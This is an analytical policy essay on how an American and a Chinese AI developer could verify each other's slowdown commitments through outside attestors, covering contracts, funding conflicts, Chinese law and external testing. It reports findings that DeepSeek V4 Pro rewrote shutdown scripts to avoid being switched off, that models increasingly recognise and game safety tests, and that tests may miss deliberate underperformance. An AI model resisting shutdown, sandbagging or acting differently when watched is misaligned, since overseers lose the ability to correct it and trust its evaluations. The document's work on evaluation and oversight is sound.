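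The contract also has to cover the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the harness's effect. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If the agreement gave the attestor B's model but not its harness, the model might test below the agreed capability level while B's researchers, using the harness, got performance well above it.

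Good access terms don't help much if the developer can decline to renew them. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum conditions, because it cannot stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. An evaluator who wants access again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions renewal. METR's account of its pilot, which describes a high bar for contesting redactions, suggests that METR felt this pressure.

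A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove part of a developer's leverage over them. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, has published an open letter on the conditions for embedded evaluators, and Bak-Coleman notes that this model closely follows the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Like the bank supervisors Amodei describes, those inspectors work for a regulator, and a plant has to let them in to keep operating. A developer that admits METR, by contrast, can end the arrangement and continue training models.

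Illinois has gone some way towards such a duty with SB 315, which requires third-party compliance audits from 2028. A developer that must be audited violates the law if it turns the auditors away, and it would find it hard to withdraw unnoticed because everyone knows who should have been audited. The accord signed in Washington contains no comparable legal duty.

But a duty to be audited doesn't oblige a company to admit a particular auditor. If the company can choose its auditor and replace it every year, the auditor will still be under pressure to please it. A long fixed appointment that the company can't end early would help more. So would having somebody else choose the auditor, though A and B would then have to agree on who chooses. A statutory audit would also presumably test compliance only with the duties in the statute, which don't include a private promise to a Chinese competitor.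 A could ask the same auditors to check that promise during the same visit, under a separate contract.

The 2028 start date for audits is also awkward, because in December 2026 it is more than a year away, and people calling for a slowdown worry about what AI may do to the pace of research before then. Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Amodei has already asked for legislation. A company has an obvious commercial motive for wanting its competitors bound by terms it has accepted, but the terms might still be good.

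Publication rights and notice of withdrawal don't need a statute. A and B could write them into the contract with the attestor from the start:

- The attestor issues its statement on a fixed date, without showing the verdict to the developer first. The developer may check a longer report for secrets, but only after the verdict has gone out.
- Either developer may leave, but the attestor tells the other within, say, two days. It gives the date and doesn't speculate about the reason.
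- The attestor reports any refused request that prevented it from reaching a conclusion.
- If no statement arrives by the due date, both sides treat this as a withdrawal.

The first of these terms is the hardest for a company to accept. Developers like to see a draft because evaluators make mistakes, and METR corrected details after the four companies read theirs. As a compromise, the attestor could let B correct facts during the examination, keep a written record of each correction, and close the file before deciding. This would prevent B from withdrawing after reading an accusation.

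The last term guards against pressure on the attestor, such as a government order to stay quiet or a threat from B to sue. If silence counts as withdrawal, A learns of the problem without the attestor having to break an order.

### If only the American developer is bound

Suppose that A's evaluators have a right to enter under American law, B's evaluator has only a contract with B, and the attestor again catches nine breaches in ten when it can examine a developer. If A were in breach, it could not withdraw, and the attestor would catch it 90 per cent of the time. If B were in breach, it would withdraw 70 per cent of the time, leaving A with no examination of B, so the attestor would catch it only 27 per cent of the time.

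A clean attestation about B would still be useful. On these numbers, with a 20 per cent starting chance of breach, a clean attestation lowers the chance to 2.4 per cent for a developer that couldn't leave, and to 0.8 per cent for one that could have left but didn't. The second figure is lower because most developers in breach leave before the attestor has found anything. But A no longer gets a verdict every time, and the cases without one are mostly the ones it cares about.

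How A should read an exit depends on who might have ordered it. In the earlier example a visible exit meant a 64 per cent chance of breach. Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that Beijing will pull B out for reasons unrelated to B's conduct, such as a quarrel over tariffs. Compliant developers would then leave 37 per cent of the time and those in breach 79 per cent, so an exit would mean only a 35 per cent chance of breach. B could hide behind its government even with full notice. (Washington could pull A out of the arrangement too, whatever Illinois requires.)

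A Chinese developer's terms can give an evaluator more freedom to report than an American developer's. DeepSeek could neither revise nor veto Concordia's findings about its model, whereas Anthropic still had a veto over one of METR's reviews in October. But Concordia's contract covered only one model, and DeepSeek had no legal duty to sign it or to sign another.

A's legal duty to be audited also weakens its bargaining position. In an ordinary bargain, A could respond to B's departure by shutting out its own inspectors. A can't make that threat if the law keeps them there, but it can stop the reports to B. The law would require A to undergo an audit, but not to send the result to a Chinese developer, so A should keep the statutory audit and the attestation to B in separate contracts. This lets A withhold only unpublished findings. B can read anything American auditors publish about A without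 giving anything in return, just as any Chinese developer can already read METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is moving.

Shorter attestation periods would limit the damage. With quarterly attestations, B could leave its safeguards off from January 1 and A might not find out until April. With monthly ones, A would learn that something was wrong after about four weeks and could stop holding back, although each examination would be shallower and the attestor would need more staff.

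The agreement could also require each developer to deposit a large sum with a bank in a third country and forfeit it if it withdrew without the agreed notice or missed an attestation. A deposit doesn't depend on Chinese law, and it would deter a company that wanted to leave only to avoid embarrassment. It would do little to stop one that thought a few months of secret progress were worth more than the deposit. To guard against that, A would need its own promise to lapse automatically if B's attestation didn't arrive, without having to negotiate further or prove a breach.

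## Who funds the evaluators and whether the money compromises them

Firm contract terms wouldn't reassure A and B much if someone could punish the attestor by cutting off its funding. The nonprofit evaluators get most of their money from donations, which have recently become large.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. In November 2025, it had said that its three main lines of work could each make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. At that rate, roughly $15 million a year, the new money would last nearly five years, although METR has taken on more work since then and donors may pay in instalments. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative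 raised about $38 million for a joint project with RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the amounts of nearly all the donations of $70,000 or more that Epoch has received. In October 2026, Epoch received $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient has given Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96 per cent of the total from donations with published amounts. Coefficient also supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

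METR names many of its donors but doesn't say how much each one gave, and its confidentiality policy lists funding among the kinds of information it may restrict. B therefore couldn't tell whether METR depends on one donor, whereas anyone can see that Epoch does. Before committing to anything, B should ask METR for the amounts, under a confidentiality agreement if some donors want privacy.

### METR's rules on donations

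METR takes no money from AI companies, so no developer can respond to a bad review by cutting METR's funding. But developers still provide free use of their models, and METR's rule against taking company money doesn't cover people who own shares in those companies.

METR's *Why donate?* adds that METR can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR listed this policy among its own conflicting incentives, though the post doesn't show that it took any such gifts. The ban is a real improvement, because under the old policy people at the companies METR examined could have supplied almost half of its budget.

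The ban is also about to become expensive for METR, which will have to turn away donations from Anthropic's founders and employees while other nonprofits compete for them. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees will become millionaires, though most can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until next spring.

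The wording apparently still allows donations from former employees and investors. A current employee could also donate to a general AI safety fund without mentioning METR, and the fund could then choose METR on its own. METR already takes money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Gifts through the donation site every.org reach METR in batches, which may make it harder to check who gave them. METR could ask pooled funds to keep AI employees' money out of its grants, and B would want the same rule to cover employees of Chinese developers.

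Staff holdings are a separate matter from funding. METR's founder, Barnes, says she sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman quotes a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy that covers the conflicts of staff who worked on an assessment. An attestor should apply the same test to its donors.

### Free use of models

Developers sell the use of their models by the token, a small unit of text. METR takes large quantities of free tokens and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars doesn't make METR independent, because tokens are the main thing these companies sell.

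METR hasn't published the total cost of its usage, but the theft of its key in March gives an idea of the scale. The thief used about $600,000 worth in three weeks, which would come to over $10 million in a year. METR's own usage may be much lower, but paying full price for it could still take a noticeable share of its budget.

If OpenAI stopped supplying METR with tokens for public models, METR could buy them like any other customer, and $71 million would cover a lot of tokens. But no donor can buy METR access to an unreleased model, so METR would still depend on developers for that access even if it paid full price for everything else.

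METR acknowledges that several developers give it continuing free access for research, even when it isn't evaluating anything for them. This is harder to justify than free access during an examination, when it would be odd to charge the inspector. An attestor could accept free use of the model it is examining and pay for all other access.

Embedded evaluators also receive another kind of support from their hosts. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, uses company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should avoid financial and operational dependence, but an embedded team inevitably depends on its host for its daily work. A and B could at least provide the same support on the same terms.

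### Whether like-minded donors set the agenda

Donors influence what evaluators study more than what they find. A foundation that worries about losing control of AI will pay for research on rogue agents before research on privacy or unemployment, so the published evidence can lean toward the donor's concerns even if nobody falsifies a result.

METR's donors are more varied than its critics suggest. They include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, as well as Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have closer links to the effective altruism movement. Without the amounts, we can't tell which group METR relies on more. Epoch's figures show more clearly that it depends on Coefficient, and it would struggle to replace the money if Coefficient lost interest in a subject.

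Like-minded donors would do less harm to an attestor than to a research group. When A and B write their promise, they decide what the attestor examines, so a donor can't redirect the examination towards a favourite subject. But a donor could stop funding the examination. METR raised its $71 million for work such as tracking AI that improves itself, assessing risks and investigating incidents. A donor who funded that work might not want to fund years of visits to a Chinese developer.

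Shared donors also make it harder to find an independent second opinion. If A and B asked Redwood to check Epoch's work, Redwood and Epoch would both rely on Coefficient for funding, which is the kind of dependency an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule out.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The clearest documented stake is the early investment in Anthropic by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, the main funders of Coefficient Giving. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces a New York Times report on the investment. Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether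 it is connected to an evaluator.

Coefficient's link to METR is weaker than its links to Epoch and Redwood. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its donors, but Gyges claims that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that there is no proof. If the claim is right and the money is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14 per cent of that total. METR would notice losing that much but could carry on without it.

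Suppose that a foundation holds $5 billion of A's shares and pays for part of the attestor's work. If the attestor finds that A broke its promise and A's shares fall by 2 per cent, the foundation loses $100 million, which is more than METR raised in its record six months. A finding against B costs the foundation nothing and might raise the value of its shares in A. So B has reason to worry that the donor favours A, even if the donor never contacts the inspectors.

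There is evidence on the other side. Moskovitz says that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down, which someone protecting a share price wouldn't usually say. Holding the shares in a nonprofit removes the motive of personal gain, although the nonprofit will have more to give away if the price rises. METR has also criticised Anthropic's reports several times.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this kind of defence. It argues that the damage comes from reducing the recipient's capacity to produce findings that threaten a funder, whether or not the recipient currently needs that capacity. Bak-Coleman makes a similar point by asking how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded charities that set up the oil industry's evaluators. He doesn't think moving shares into a charitable vehicle solves the problem, because he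 objects to the structure rather than anyone's intentions.

B can't observe the inspectors' motives, so it makes sense for B to judge their funding structure. But a strict version of this standard would exclude almost anyone who could pay, including A and B. A more useful rule would exclude donors with a large stake in either developer and require the others to declare their holdings. METR could probably meet this rule because its donor base is broad, but Epoch would have trouble without Coefficient's funding.

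Epoch has a more direct problem, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It holds them as part of a diversified portfolio and explains that any gains would help it most in situations where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge for a research group that expects to be busier if AI advances quickly. But an attestor couldn't hold these stocks, because a slowdown it was helping to verify might reduce the value of its savings. Selling them would be much easier for Epoch than finding a new main donor.

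Donors' fortunes create the same difficulty on a larger scale. Stan reports a projection by Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic has now gone public, but the estimate still depends on the value of the shares. A successful agreement to slow down could lower AI valuations and leave donors with less to give. An evaluator could then lose funding because its work succeeded, even if no donor wanted to punish it. The simplest protection is for the evaluator to collect enough cash to cover the whole job before starting it.

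### British and European money

METR doesn't publish how much it gets from Britain's AI Security Institute or the European AI Office, but the European contract is only a small part of its income, so losing it probably wouldn't threaten METR. Epoch has also consulted for the European office and for Britain's science and technology department.

Neither the British nor the European funder has an obvious reason to favour A over B, but B could object that the money comes from governments friendly to Washington, which adds to the concerns about METR's other Western ties. METR could remove this objection at little cost by giving up both sources before it began work for A and B. This would help only a little, since its private donors are also overwhelmingly Western, and B might care more about METR's ties to RAND.

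### Other ways to pay

The table compares today's donations with four alternatives. The last column shows whether B could accept each arrangement for the attestor that examines A. A would have to make the same judgment about the attestor that examines B.

| Source of money | Who could cut it off after an unwelcome finding | Could the other country's developer accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | A large donor, when its grant ends | Perhaps, if donors disclose amounts and hold no large stakes |
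| Fees from the developer examined | That developer, when the contract ends | Only with a long fixed term and payment in advance |
| A levy on many developers | The contributors together, or any one of them if the levy is voluntary | Only if companies from both countries help run the fund |
| Grants from one government | A ministry or legislature | Unlikely if the government is A's or a close ally |
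| Equal contributions from both countries | Either side, by missing a payment | Probably |

The largest sums come from fees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each, far more than METR has raised. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is funding the work directly but says that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. Accenture is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies already have a lot of business to protect.

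The collapse of the energy company Enron is the usual warning about fees. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Concordia's fixed payment from DeepSeek avoids one version of this problem, but Concordia still has an incentive to please DeepSeek in the hope of being hired again. Epoch, whose clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish. That protects what Epoch writes, but a displeased client can still give its next contract to another evaluator.

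Koivula and Tlaie would have frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors who worked with only one company. Their model is Germany's TÜV, a technical inspection system that began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a brewery explosion in 1865.

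A percentage levy would work badly for two companies of different sizes. If A spent $100 billion and B spent $19 billion, A would supply about 84 per cent of the fund, and B would see it as A's fund. The companies could split the votes equally, but A might then ask why it was paying five times as much.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examine proposals for an industry-funded American body modelled on the organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They also expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept such a body's authority. Beijing is even less likely to accept it than these American allies are.

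Two of their suggestions would suit A and B well. One is that only neutral funders from outside the industry should pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the companies pay for shared testing equipment. A donor from outside the industry could pay for writing the protocol, and A and B could pay for the inspections. The other is to put multiyear funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

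Government grants would free the attestor from having to please the companies, but would make it answer to a state. An American grant to the attestor that examines A would confirm B's suspicions, just as a Chinese grant to the evaluator at B would confirm A's. With paired evaluators, state money would weaken trust in reviews of past conduct more than in tests that the other side re-runs. Both sides would more easily accept a grant from a third country if it had no leading developer and no military alliance with either side.

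Equal contributions look best for a private agreement between two companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their two deepest levels of audit would cost several million dollars a year. If auditing each company cost $5 million a year, a three-year agreement would cost $30 million, or $15 million each, which is trivial for a company that spends tens of billions on computing.

Either company could stop paying after a bad verdict. The companies could prevent this by depositing the full $30 million with a bank in a third country before the first inspection. The bank would pay the attestor on fixed dates regardless of the inspection results, and neither company could recover its share by leaving. An accused company could still refuse to renew after three years, but by then the attestor would have finished the work it had promised.

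A and B could also each pay for the other's examination, since each wants the other inspected thoroughly. The payment would have to be fixed, because a bonus for finding a breach would encourage false accusations. The attestor might still be tempted to accuse the company it was examining in order to please the payer, but the temptation would be the same at both companies, and a joint deposit would reduce it.

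Paying a Chinese evaluator from the same deposit could be harder, because Chinese limits on foreign-funded groups might apply to any American money it received.

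## Whether Chinese developers and authorities would let them in

A joint deposit could pay someone to inspect B, but the inspector would still have to get in. METR needed only the company's agreement to work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. In China, it would also need police permission to operate as a foreign nonprofit and some assurance that taking its findings out of the country wouldn't be a crime.

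### What Chinese developers allow now

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release. The closest case since then is Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came too late to count as pre-release testing. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*), and Concordia published its results fifteen weeks later. Concordia's testers also had only black-box access.

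Other tests may have taken place in private. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Nobody disclosed what the evaluation covered or when it took place.

Chinese developers publish little about their safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of these models, and only nine had one by launch. Another 13 had some safety disclosure but no matching result, and the researchers found no disclosure for the remaining 813. The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, and without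 a similar count of American releases it can't show how far behind China is.

Developers outside China have safety problems too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. But some developers have accepted far more outside testing than any Chinese company is known to have accepted. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for a single developer, one of which had continuous access for two to three weeks before release.

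One explanation for Chinese companies' silence about AI risks is commercial. Experts told Digitimes that Beijing is alert to threats from AI, so Chinese companies keep risk information quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. American companies publish risk reports partly because the reports help them raise money. If this explanation is right, even a favourable public statement from an attestor would do more harm to a Chinese developer than to an American one, because it would draw attention to the risk.

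DeepSeek has become more open about its procedures. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. It can release a model weaker than the best downloadable one under ordinary procedures. A stronger model must be tested without its safety filters and approved by an ethics committee before DeepSeek releases the weights. If the model matches the leading closed ones in any area, DeepSeek must also document a margin of safety.

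Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will always keep safety promises they wrote themselves, especially when the promises conflict with their commercial interests.

An attestor could check much of this policy, including whether the committee met, whether staff tested the model without filters, and whether the testing team was separate from the release team. The margin of safety would be harder to check, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. The policy also concentrates on what DeepSeek distributes, but A is worried about a model that B may never distribute.

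### The law on foreign nonprofits

A law in force since January 2017 lets foreign non-governmental organisations like METR work in mainland China in two ways, both overseen by the police. They can open a representative office or carry out a temporary activity with a Chinese partner.

To open an office, METR would first need a Chinese sponsor from an official list, usually a government department, that agreed to supervise its work. It would then apply to the public security authorities. An applicant must have existed and been active abroad for at least two years, a requirement METR has met only since December 2025, counting from its start as a separate nonprofit. The sponsor would have to approve the office's plan of activities every year. If the police suspected a violation, they could enter the office, question people, and copy or seal documents, so the attestor could never keep A's secrets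 there.

Finding a sponsor would probably be the hardest part, because a department gains little from sponsoring a foreign group and may be blamed if something goes wrong. METR would be asking it to take that risk so that Americans could inspect one of China's most prized companies.

A temporary activity is easier to arrange. The Chinese partner files the paperwork at least 15 days before the start, and the activity can last up to a year, long enough for four quarterly attestations. The foreign group's money goes through the partner's bank account. The police must receive a written report on what the group did and how it spent the money within 30 days of the activity's end. The attestor would have to word this report as carefully as the attestation.

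The law also requires the partner to be a state body, an official mass organisation, a public institution or a registered social organisation. Ordinary companies don't qualify, so B couldn't sponsor its own inspection. A social enterprise such as Concordia could sponsor one only if it had the right kind of registration, while a public university would qualify easily. The law therefore pushes a foreign nonprofit towards partners with ties to the state, the ones A has the most reason to distrust.

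Foreign research institutes in science and engineering that cooperate with Chinese counterparts are an exception and come under separate rules. METR might be able to use this exception to write test tasks with a university laboratory, but inspecting B's sign-off records would be hard to describe as academic exchange.

Being a nonprofit is a disadvantage. The law also forbids foreign nonprofits from engaging in profit-making activities in China, so METR would need legal advice before accepting B's share of the fee. A commercial firm such as Accenture could avoid this law by working through a Chinese subsidiary, though it would still face the same rules on information.

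### What an inspector could write down and take home

An attestor collects information about a Chinese company for the benefit of an American one. Several Chinese laws restrict this, and their vague wording makes it hard to know in advance what an attestor may do.

The Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules require a government assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad. Broadly, this means data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Since March 2024, companies haven't had to treat data as important for this purpose unless a regulator has notified them or published a category that covers it. This makes sharing easier, but the position could change quickly. For example, B could lawfully share its logs in January and have to stop in February if a ministry added the training records of large models to a list of important data.

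The same law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. That would help protect B if its records stayed with a Chinese partner. But if an American court ordered METR to produce them, METR's staff in California would have to try to comply, and the partner would break Chinese law by helping.

The law on state secrets, which China revised in 2024, is less predictable because it covers science and technology as well as defence, and officials decide what counts as secret. An inspector reading B's logs might come across a model that B had built for a ministry. B could remove such files beforehand, but it could also remove the records of a hidden training run. A Chinese official with clearance could check the removals, but A would have little reason to believe the official.

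Of these laws, the counter-espionage law is the most frightening for an individual inspector. Since July 2023 it has covered documents and data related to "national security and interests" as well as state secrets and intelligence. That might include a note that B's barrier to the internet has a hole, or a test result showing that B's private model is far ahead of anything it has released.

Interviews with B's engineers may also be restricted. Under rules from 2004, a foreign organisation can't itself carry out a market or social survey in China. It has to hire a licensed Chinese agency, and each social survey also needs official approval. The definition of a social survey includes interviews and observation, but it isn't clear whether that covers interviews B has agreed to. The attestor should get a written answer from the statistics authorities before interviewing anyone.

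China has also started to control exports of AI. In June 2026, officials led by the Ministry of Commerce began discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. The Trivium China Podcast mentioned possible limits on sending model weights and training data abroad. China had introduced new controls by late October, and Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* said they did not mean the end of open-weight models. This suggests B could still publish models, but if the controls cover unpublished weights, B would need a licence to send its private model to a neutral data centre in Singapore.

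Inspectors would avoid many of these problems if they left their notes on site and reported only one agreed sentence. If that sentence were "B kept the commitment", they would export almost no information. "B did not keep the commitment" is just as short, but an official could more easily call it harmful to the national interest.

### The raid on the Mintz Group

On 20 March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients considering doing business with them. They detained five employees, all Chinese nationals. The foreign ministry said the firm was suspected of illegal business operations. That summer, Beijing's statistics bureau penalised Mintz for carrying out 37 foreign-related surveys without approval. The fine and confiscated income came to about 10.7 million yuan, or $1.5 million. All five were free by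 March 2025.

An attestor would be in a better position than Mintz because B would have invited it. Mintz's clients often want information that the company under investigation would prefer to hide, and they don't ask the company's permission. But B's invitation would protect the attestor less if the attestor were about to accuse B of a breach. B would then have a reason to complain to the authorities about how the inspectors had collected their evidence, and it could easily base that complaint on the survey rules.

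The five detained employees were local staff, so no foreign embassy could help them. The Chinese members of a mixed team would likewise bear most of the legal risk.

Fear of detention could also change what inspectors report. Suppose A thinks there is one chance in three that an inspector who found a breach would be too frightened to report it. The chance of catching a breach, *d* in the earlier formula, falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and a clean attestation raises A's estimate from 0.7 to about 0.85 instead of 0.96.

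The Chinese government could reduce the fear of prosecution by promising in writing not to charge anyone for acts within an approved inspection plan. The attestor could also leave the verdict to colleagues outside China, so that its Chinese staff could be blamed for less. Neither measure would fully protect someone whose family lives in Beijing.

### The tests China already runs

A foreign evaluator would have to work alongside a domestic system with mostly different aims. Companies must pass government assessments, which focus on content, before they launch AI services for the public. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, found that the authorities still focus on information security and AI outputs, and that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own.

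The best-documented safety tests come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes tests of 15 models that CAICT released in July 2025. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT sorted them into four levels of risk:

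| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT, a state institute, was willing to rate 11 of 15 models from three leading companies as medium or high risk. But it anonymises most of its results. For example, it wrote that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200 per cent under attack. Anonymity may be how CAICT persuades companies to take part, but it wouldn't work for A and B because an attestation has to name the company.

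CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. Voluntary registration is a sensible way to test products, but it lets developers leave out models they want to hide.

Some Chinese evaluators name the companies they test. In October 2026, a Chinese safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). Unflattering findings about a famous Chinese company can therefore be published in China, at least when they concern a product and come from a Chinese group.

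Nobody in China's system is responsible for checking how developers use their models internally. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing whose views Ding summarises, says that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. China's network of AI safety institutions, CnAISDA, did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied it.

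Official interest in A's concern has been modest. A major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was drawing attention to that risk. China has no inspectorate that the attestor would compete with, which removes one source of resistance but also means that no agency has an established procedure for letting it in.

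### Testing from outside China

Much Chinese AI can be tested without anyone's permission. In June 2025, METR published tests of six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It accessed them through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models. METR ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, for 1,048 runs per model. Model usage for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, cost $291, according to METR's data.

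METR measured the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. The figure was about 31 minutes for the newest DeepSeek model, with a range of 13 to 64, and about 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which came out six weeks earlier. METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. All of these models are now obsolete, but the limitations METR listed still matter. It had spent only about a day trying to get the best performance from each model, and its tests couldn't reliably detect a model that was deliberately underperforming.

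The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found security and censorship risks, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's built-in safeguards failed almost completely under attack.

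Concordia's report on the August version of V4 Pro is the most thorough recent example. It compared the model with its predecessor and three rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found its dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases without added safeguards, and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia warned that the model often recognised this kind of test, so both figures need careful interpretation.

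That problem has grown quickly. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, reported in June 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 showed awareness of being tested in 60 per cent of scenarios, as Constantin recounts. Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). An evaluator can no longer assume that the model behaved normally in those scenarios, though it may not have behaved differently in all of them.

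Downloaded weights help an evaluator somewhat with this. The evaluator can run the model on its own machines, disguise the tests in many ways and study the model's internals, all without the developer seeing the questions. It doesn't need a secure enclave like the one in AVERI's pilot with Google, but it may need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would require 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

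### What released weights cannot show

Suppose B publishes a model on 10 April, and American tests show that it can do a week of an AI researcher's work. Large models take months to train and test, so A can be fairly sure that B had some version of it before the end of March. But the weights contain no record of whether B's researchers used it in March, whether the log was running, whether the barrier to the internet held, or whether a human signed off on training runs, so B may have kept its promise.

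If B publishes only weaker models, A learns even less. B may have nothing better, or it may be using something much better in private. Testing every Chinese model on the internet wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

Hosted models have the same limitation, and the developer can also change the model or its filters between tests. Open weights stay the same, so two evaluators can be sure they tested the same model.

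Under its new policy, DeepSeek may keep the weights of its most capable models private if releasing them would be too dangerous. Many safety researchers would want that, but outsiders could then download only the weaker models, which could make outside testing less informative. A therefore has a greater need for someone inside B when B restricts its releases.

### Why B and Beijing might agree

Foreign customers give B one reason to accept outside evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open models have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and possibly cloud business. American restrictions would threaten some of that. A proposal in Just Security would make access to the American market conditional on safety tests for every model, including Chinese open-weight ones. Under such a rule, B would want test results from someone Washington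 trusted.

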